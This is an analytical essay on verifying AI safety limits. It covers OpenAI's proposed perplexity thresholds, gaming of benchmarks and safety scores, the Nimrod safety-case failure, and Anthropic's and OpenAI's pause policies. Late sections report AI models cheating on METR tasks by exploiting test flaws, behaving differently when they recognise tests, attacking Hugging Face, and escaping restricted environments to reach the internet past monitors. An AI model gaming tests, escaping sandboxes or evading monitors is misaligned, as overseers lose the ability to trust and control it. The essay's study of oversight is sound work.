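Member states compiled their own budget figures, and Eurostat could question the figures but had no legal power to audit the accounts. In October 2004 Almunia proposed direct checks on national data, more staff for longer inspection visits, and common standards for the independence of national statistical offices. That December the European Commission (2004) found weaknesses in both Eurostat's work and Greece's.

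Governments agreed to more thorough visits but withheld audit powers. Eurostat's teams went to Greece several times between 2006 and 2008 but could not rely on the information they were given. Eurostat discovered that transfers from the Greek budget to DEKA, a state-owned company, appeared in DEKA's income for 2003 and 2004 but not in the budget balance from which Greece calculated its deficit, so the money improved DEKA's accounts without worsening the budget balance. In October 2009 Greece raised its 2008 deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%.

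A July 2010 regulation gave Eurostat access to the accounts of central, regional and local governments and social security funds when it saw a significant risk of error. Eurostat could also ask for the detailed records behind a figure. Since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence.

These powers would have made Greece's omissions in the 1990s much riskier, but they would not have stopped the euro tax or the France Télécom payment, which were public. The fines have also been small. In 2015 ministers fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending. The maximum for an economy of Spain's size was about €2 billion.

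## Perplexity as a proposed limit on frontier AI

Lithuania missed qualifying for the euro by 0.07 points on a number that depended on which countries the Commission counted. AI developers have now begun to discuss numerical limits too. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits for their models, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people could monitor AI better. Sam Altman backed the idea, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated it in the OpenAI essay on human control quoted in the first section.

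The proposal would have all competing developers stop at the same line, so none would hold a sole right to build frontier AI, much as with the shared computing limit in Finke's paper. It is still relevant to an exclusive project because one of the leading companies is trying to tie permission to build stronger AI to a number, and anyone who wrote the rules of an exclusive project would face the same choices.

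### The limit and the condition for passing it

Perplexity defines only the limit at which a developer must stop. The condition for continuing past that limit corresponds to an exit criterion and does not involve perplexity.

The condition is monitorability, meaning roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes Pachocki's one example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misconduct. Pachocki doesn't say what would count as a successor, and according to PYMNTS he didn't set a first limit or a date.

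That leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A developer in a hurry could build a slightly better monitor and call it the successor. A more cautious rival, or one that was behind and wanted time, could insist that the monitor catch every kind of misconduct testers could think of. To settle the argument, the parties would need to agree on a detection rate, a list of behaviours to detect and which models to test the monitor on.

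Even then, the evidence might not carry over to models past the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware that they are being tested. A monitor that worked on every model within the limit could therefore fail on the first model past it. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and because of it sceptics would always have a respectable reason to say that the condition has not been met.

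Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, goes further. He thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the default rule matters more than the condition for resuming. The limit would formally stay in place by default, but because it would be a voluntary commitment among competitors, it would last only until one of them gave up waiting. Pachocki himself warns that AI-assisted research could bring a surge of advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than progress in monitoring.

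### What perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure log-perplexity, a developer takes held-out text, meaning text that it kept out of training, and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that really did come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all N tokens:

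log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1, so lower scores are better, and a developer crosses a limit by scoring below it.

The table below lists the values OpenAI published, as reported by The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Assuming natural logarithms, the third column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

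| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

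One recent model, at about 0.76, began to answer open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems for over a year.

Perplexity has two advantages as a limit. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, works by lowering perplexity, so developers can watch the score during training and stop before they reach the limit. Perplexity also measures a result, so the limit would not need regular tightening as pretraining algorithms improved, unlike the 2023 consortium's limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who, speaking personally, similarly called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

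The link between the score and danger is much weaker. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI doesn't know what models scoring between 0.68 and 0.70 will be able to do. A limit at 0.70 would be extrapolated from a handful of models made by one company.

The choice of limit would also matter to rivals. OpenAI already has models below 0.8. If the first limit were 0.80 and applied only to new models, OpenAI could keep using its existing models while developers behind it were barred from going below 0.80, and it would earn something close to a monopoly rent. A limit of 0.70 would leave developers more room to improve their models and would constrain the leader first. Nothing in the proposal suggests that OpenAI wants the limit at 0.80, but any common limit needs a rule for models that have already crossed it.

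### Which text, and whose

Perplexity is always measured on some particular text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that developers usually report a single figure for held-out data that mixes different kinds of language. The mix affects the figure.

A hypothetical model, A, scores 0.6 on computer code and 1.0 on prose, where lower is better. It scores 0.80 on an even mix. The same model scores 0.88 if 30% of the tokens are code (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1.0) and 0.72 if 70% are. A hypothetical rival, B, is weaker on code (0.7) and stronger on prose (0.8). The limit in this example is 0.78.

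| Share of code in the test | Model A | Model B | Who has crossed 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.77 | B |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.75 | B |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.73 | A and B |

A's developer would want a test with little code, because its model would then look much less capable and the developer could keep training. B's developer has crossed the limit in every version of the test, so it would want the 70% mix, which also stops A's developer. If an exclusive project used perplexity to decide what outsiders may build, incumbents facing outsiders with models like A would ask for more code in the test, and the outsiders would ask for more prose.

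All of them could give honest reasons. People who mainly fear cyberattacks should weight code heavily, while those who mainly fear mass persuasion should favor prose. The mix of code and prose therefore depends partly on which dangers people want the limit to track, and statisticians cannot decide that.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in practice. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 models on three mixes (web text, code and miscellaneous data). Scores on the three correlated strongly, and his main result barely depended on which mix he used. Real models probably differ less sharply than A and B do. But a correlation only means that the models keep roughly the same order. If nearly every model scores lower on code than on prose, adding code moves all of them towards a fixed limit, and knowing their order is not enough to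 tell which ones have crossed it. The developers of these models also had no perplexity limit to avoid when they trained them.

OpenAI's own figures come from held-out parts of its internal codebase. Pachocki chose this data because the company relies on those numbers most, and he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Private test data is reasonable for an internal chart, but it would be a serious defect in a common limit because outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement. According to thezvi, OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of the company's curve is an artefact of measurement, partly because recent models have trained more on code. Ivanov's results suggest that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

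Another difficulty is that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.62, so the second model appears to have crossed limits that the first has not. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

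Three defenders of the proposal replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Davidmanheim objects that someone acting in good faith would not leave competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair to them. That seems a little harsh on an opening proposal that also gave rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, but whoever drafts the first version of a metric does have a real advantage.

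### What a perplexity limit would miss

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity, Mint reports. Developers use different test and training data, so scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The largest gap in a perplexity limit, as a safety measure, is probably that it misses capability gained after pretraining. Developers go on to train a model to follow instructions and reason at length, which can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI's own chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just past those two models' scores would have allowed nearly all the progress between them, including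 the development of reasoning models.

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when perplexity is held fixed. He fitted a linear regression to open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined measure of benchmark results) from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

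Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold under a real cap, because developers would move money and staff from pretraining to the stages the limit does not cover, and progress there might speed up. His sample is also small, at 19 models, and includes none from the closed frontier. Half speed could still be worthwhile, as he says, but an agreement that called it a halt would mislead the governments relying on it.

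Successive limits are hard to space because the lowest possible score is unknown. It must be above 0, since some of any text is unpredictable. If it were 0.60 on OpenAI's data, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. If it were 0.50, the same steps would remove a third and then a quarter. Negotiators who set limits at 0.70 and 0.65 would not know how large a jump in ability they were permitting.

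Developers could also distort the measurement deliberately, because a limit on capability gives them a reason to make their models look worse. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never produce the letter Z gives probability zero to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it can be as capable as its makers like. A smaller distortion would be enough in practice. If a developer made its model assign very low probabilities to 1% of tokens, raising the loss on each by 10 points, the average loss would rise by 0.10, for example from 0.70 to 0.80.

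A verifier who could see the loss on each token would catch a trick that crude. Davidmanheim also thinks that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, except where a developer sabotages it on a known set of text. Developers also have a reason to report strong performance. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and customers and investors prefer more capable models. A company that published one score for verifiers, customers and investors would make its model less attractive by understating its performance, much as Microsoft would have had to talk down its own investment to resist a finding under the profit test. That drawback would seem small if the alternative were to stop training.

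### Supporters, rivals and the missing verifier

Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". He was more guarded about the essay that followed, calling limits on superintelligence a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Some support came from people who study AI risk outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

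Thezvi, who supports publication but doubts that perplexity alone is enough, asked Anthropic and Google to do the same. He does not mind if the first figures can't be compared across companies, since changes from one model to the next within a company are already informative. That is true for outsiders who want to follow the pace of progress, but a common limit has to compare companies, so it needs a deliberate solution to that problem.

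The Vanguard USA noted that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it described any other developer agreeing. PYMNTS reported that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a different plan on 30 November, the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his plan would have the law block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values. He also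 wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a much more capable model could help build its successors, except in safety work.

Anthropic has started with a weaker limit of its own. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would improve later ones, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period is harder to distort than a perplexity score because everyone can count days, but like the dates in the treaty proposals, it doesn't measure whether the danger has passed.

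VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, count Google DeepMind among the companies that called for strict limits that day. DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control but, in their account, did not mention a metric. The copy of the column in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) also quotes an opponent, David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small laboratories, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. A perplexity limit would be less open to that charge, at least for developers with small models, since they would be far from the limit.

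The OpenAI essay and Pachocki's post do not specify who would measure perplexity or who would judge monitorability. Altman has suggested that the discussion could serve the White House accord of September, in which companies agreed to develop common standards. That accord, however, leaves audits to the companies. Under Amodei's more definite plan, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.

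Evaluators with that access could make perplexity a much better measure. They could collect fresh text after a model's training ended, keep it secret, fix the mix of text beforehand and run the base model themselves. Ivanov's study suggests this is feasible, since he tested every model on text written after its training data ended, though he used only models that anyone can download. Without such access, a perplexity limit would repeat the euro's early arrangement, in which governments compiled the figures used to judge them. Even with access to the models, evaluators could not use it to determine which mix of text the parties should have chosen.

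### The same problem in tests of capability

OpenAI wants perplexity used alongside other evaluations, which would cover some of what it misses. Capability tests raise the counting question in another form.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR counted runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

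Suppose that on 30-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in another 40% and fails in the rest. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the model's horizon is shorter than 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and if the cheating runs are excluded, it is 67% (40 out of 60). Under either of the last two rules, the horizon is longer than 30 hours.

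The highest of METR's three figures is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months. If the limit were 50 hours, a developer near it would argue for the 11.3-hour figure, and a rival that wanted the developer to stop would argue for 270. Counting cheating as failure would be strict if a high score earned a reward, but it is lenient when a high score triggers a restriction. The more a model cheats, the lower it scores, so the models that people can trust least would reach the limit last. The high figure is not simply right either, because a model that finds a loophole in a test has not shown that it could do the work.

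Errors in the tests also affect scores. Since 2024, developers had used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, 27.6% of the set, which models had often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

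Faulty checks lower the scores of capable models, while prior exposure raises the scores of models that remember the answers. If the 82 faulty checks accepted only the original programmer's solution, a model that solved every problem in its own way would score about 84%, and a 90% requirement would favour models that had memorised the answers.

OpenAI's choice of problems also matters. Auditing the problems that models failed is an efficient way to find checks that are too strict, but it cannot find checks that are too lenient, because models pass those problems. Someone could therefore raise scores by auditing only the failures, or lower them by auditing only the successes, and would find real errors either way. OpenAI had its own models on this leaderboard, though discrediting the benchmark also discredited their past scores.

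Auditors also reviewed SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, in 2026. Researchers can replace a faulty benchmark, but an agreement that named one would need rules for who may order an audit and when, and for whether a developer that had passed under the old scoring would keep its permission. The same applies to safety benchmarks and to the tests that developers set for their own releases, where the party ordering the audit may also be the one the result clears.

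## Safety evidence produced by the party it clears

An exclusive project would need safety evidence to decide whether to build more powerful systems and whether to let other developers enter the field. Its own staff would probably produce the evidence for both decisions, since nobody else could study the most capable systems. Good results would clear the project in the first case and its potential competitors in the second, so incumbents may prefer good results about their own work and bad results about others'. They could act on either preference without falsifying data, because a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety, researchers can write an argument around a conclusion they already hold, and a developer can publish only the results that suit it.

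### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many benchmarks are meant to measure an aspect of AI safety, such as honesty or fairness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many of them mostly measure general ability. If a larger model does better on a safety benchmark simply because it is larger, its developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and everyday reasoning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary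 so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other, so the most capable model is the least safe.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with general capability at that level is about as close to it as the tests are to each other. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

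| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
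| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Scores on many of these also correlate with the amount of computation used in training (83.1% for TruthfulQA). An excluded state that wanted an easy exit criterion could propose the first four benchmarks in the table, and its developers could improve their scores by buying more chips. An incumbent could propose the last three, on which more capable models have tended to do worse. Either list would look like a reasonable set of safety tests.

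The incumbent would have a good argument for including the weapons benchmark. A developer can improve that score only by removing or suppressing dangerous knowledge, not by building a bigger model, and a safety test ought to encourage such removal or suppression.

Benchmarks for the same safety property can correlate very differently with capability. "Adversarial robustness" means resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. One older test of it correlated with capability at 81.5%, while resistance to an automated jailbreaking method correlated at −42.8%. A developer that announced better adversarial robustness could be referring to either result.

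The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose that model A is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while model B is always certain and is right 90% of the time:

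| Model | Calibration error term | Accuracy-related term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |

The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but it misleads a verifier who uses it to compare models. Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while the calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%. Model B is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better than that of Model A, which is perfectly calibrated.

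Researchers have tried to prevent this with instructions, without much success. One bias benchmark includes questions with clear answers only as a contrast to its ambiguous ones, and scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind has nonetheless reported those scores as a safety metric. They expect companies to do this most when under pressure from regulators or the public, and an exit test would create that pressure.

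The study is weaker evidence about today's frontier than its large correlations suggest. Its models date from 2024 or earlier and include one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 70 billion. The correlations could be much lower among a few leading systems of similar ability. The sample is also small. Even 26 independent models would give a correlation of 28.5% a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10% to 60%, so CrowS-Pairs could belong in either half of the table. The real uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same family.

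A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a safety score is misleading. If more capable models do repeat fewer falsehoods, TruthfulQA is recording a real improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. But a verifier, unlike a research funder, needs to know whether a system is safe enough and may not care why. The serious problem for a verifier is that the same increase in capability can improve truthfulness and add knowledge of weapons, so a test of truthfulness alone will miss a rise in overall risk.

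By 2026 the tests of dangerous knowledge had also become inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported studies including a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. An incumbent could therefore truthfully say that nobody had ruled out the danger, and an excluded state that nobody had demonstrated it.

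### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case combines separate results into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways, the nuclear industry and the armed forces have used safety cases for years, and one of the British military's safety cases went badly wrong.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, and that design changes made between about 1969 and 1989 had created the danger.

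Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The summary of the inquiry's findings, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three failed:

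- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.
- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the manufacturer's reports.
- The ministry's team then classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

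Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

Although Haddon-Cave accused BAE Systems of deliberate concealment, he put much of the failure down to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as paperwork. He thought competent work would have prevented the accident, which is plausible because the fatal hazard was already on the list of hazards and needed only a proper assessment.

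Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the review's related point that an analysis of past incidents alone could have found the Challenger shuttle safe the day before it broke up, or the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before it exploded. Finke raises a similar objection to ending an AI agreement after a period without incidents.

Haddon-Cave also criticised the form of the safety case. It sets out to argue that a system is safe, so its authors look for support and may stop looking for hazards. He gave the example of goal-structured notation, a type of chart that puts the conclusion at the top and breaks it down into smaller claims with evidence beneath them. Authors can fill in such a chart without asking what would make the conclusion false, and a large, complicated one can give readers unjustified confidence.

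He still thought safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who flew and maintained the aircraft help write them. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", because no system is absolutely safe. Kelly adds that a safety case needs one person to develop it and another with the skill to challenge its assumptions.

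### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have begun to promise arguments of this kind. Under its earlier safety policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic was committed to writing an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at a later threshold.

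A safety case for an AI system would be harder to write than the one for the Nimrod aircraft. Engineers know how fuel burns, and they could in principle have listed all of the Nimrod's hazards. Nobody has a complete list of hazards for an AI system more capable than any before it, and such a system would have no 30-year operating record to reassure or mislead people.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases because their crews knew the aircraft and would die if it failed. The staff of an exclusive AI project would know its systems best, but most of the people at risk would be elsewhere, many of them in excluded states. For those people to be represented, the project would have to give scientists from excluded states enough access to help write the safety case, and incumbents would probably object on security grounds.

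Appointing an independent reviewer would not be enough. QinetiQ was independent and had the right to ask questions, but it approved reports it had not read. An agreement could require the verifier to repeat part of the analysis and explain in writing how each serious hazard was settled, which would be difficult without reading the evidence.

These precautions guard against a safety case that is too favourable, but an incumbent judging an outside developer could misuse the same method to reach a verdict that is too unfavourable. If the exit criterion required a developer to close every hazard, the incumbent could keep adding hazards to the list, and many minor ones would block the exit as effectively as a few major ones. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An agreed rule on which hazards are serious enough to block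 an exit would help against both careless safety-case writers and obstructive incumbents.

### Twenty tests and one pass

BAE Systems misled its customer mainly by what it left out, and a developer can do the same with test results. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each test by mistake, and the developer runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer can then publish only the passes.

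A passed safety test is much weaker evidence if the developer ran many tests and reported only that at least one was a pass. Suppose a verifier starts at even odds that a system is safe, and each test independently passes a safe system 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. A pass on a single test, chosen in advance, should raise the verifier's confidence that the system is safe to 95%. If the developer ran 20 tests and reported at least one pass, confidence should rise only to 61%, because a safe system would almost always pass at least one test and an unsafe system would do so 64% of the time. A verifier who doesn't know about the other 19 tests will still be 95% confident.

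Incumbents can use the same arithmetic to keep others out of the field. Suppose an applicant must pass all 20 tests, and each test has a 5% chance of failing a safe system by mistake. There is again a 64% chance that a safe system fails at least one test and is rejected, and the incumbent could cite an actual failed test each time.

Counting every result solves most of the problem in this example. If the verifier allowed up to three failures in 20 tests, it would approve the safe system about 98% of the time and the unsafe one almost never. But real tests are not independent. If they all share a blind spot, a system that wrongly passes one will probably wrongly pass the rest, and 20 passes will be little better evidence than one.

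The verifier also has to know how many tests the developer ran. A developer that registers its tests in advance and reports all of them could still try them privately first and register only the ones it expects to pass. An exclusive project could do this easily, because nobody outside would see which tests it ran. A verifier with access to the project's computing records could compare the registered tests with those the staff had run, much as the judges in the whaling case compared Japan's planned catches with its actual ones. Even with complete records, the results could be unreliable, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

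### Anthropic's pause pledge

Developers decide for themselves what their results allow them to do next. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability thresholds and named the safeguards a model would need on reaching them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits this pledge.

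Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as with the biology tests, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later thresholds. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

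Competition was also a reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind less careful developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a stake in the outcome of its own assessment. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have brought costly safeguards or a pause. OpenAI had the opposite incentive under its contract with Microsoft, since declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations.

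The old policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company introduced its third level of safeguards, and it says it takes such precautions when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is evidence that the policy was not only public relations. But Anthropic also says those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the rule before reaching the level at which compliance might have been ruinous. Its actions and published reasons are consistent with an honest company learning that its promise was impractical, but also with a company protecting its revenue.

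Some details of the rewrite are harder to explain by impracticality alone. Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that does AI research and kept only the higher one, a model able to compress two years of past progress into one. It dropped the lower threshold, at which it had promised the affirmative case. A single company can write such a document, although Anthropic might answer that its new risk reports cover part of the same ground.

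The pledge was also weaker than many people had thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. They criticized the rewrite at first, but later decided it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow.

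Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it does not regard as binding. It has kept its existing safeguards. Outside review of the reports is mandatory only under narrow conditions, so the company still largely judges its own progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has continued to change, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July.

This history gives supporters of an exclusive project a fair argument that having no rivals would reduce the pressure to go faster, since the project could not claim that rivals were racing ahead. But the project could still rewrite its own conditions, and its members would then have a monopoly rent to protect when they did.

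### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI has stopped work on its most advanced models twice this year. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had also found that another model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's own framework committed it to pausing development at that threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

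The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It was to last until OpenAI was confident in its safeguards. This exit criterion had no measure and no outside verifier, so only OpenAI could know when it had been met. OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It gives this as its reason for wanting shared standards.

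OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing both, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

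The tests showed that OpenAI's defences had been inadequate. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably not have published such embarrassing results, but the claim that the defences had become adequate rests on OpenAI's repairs and its own judgement of them. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice too late.

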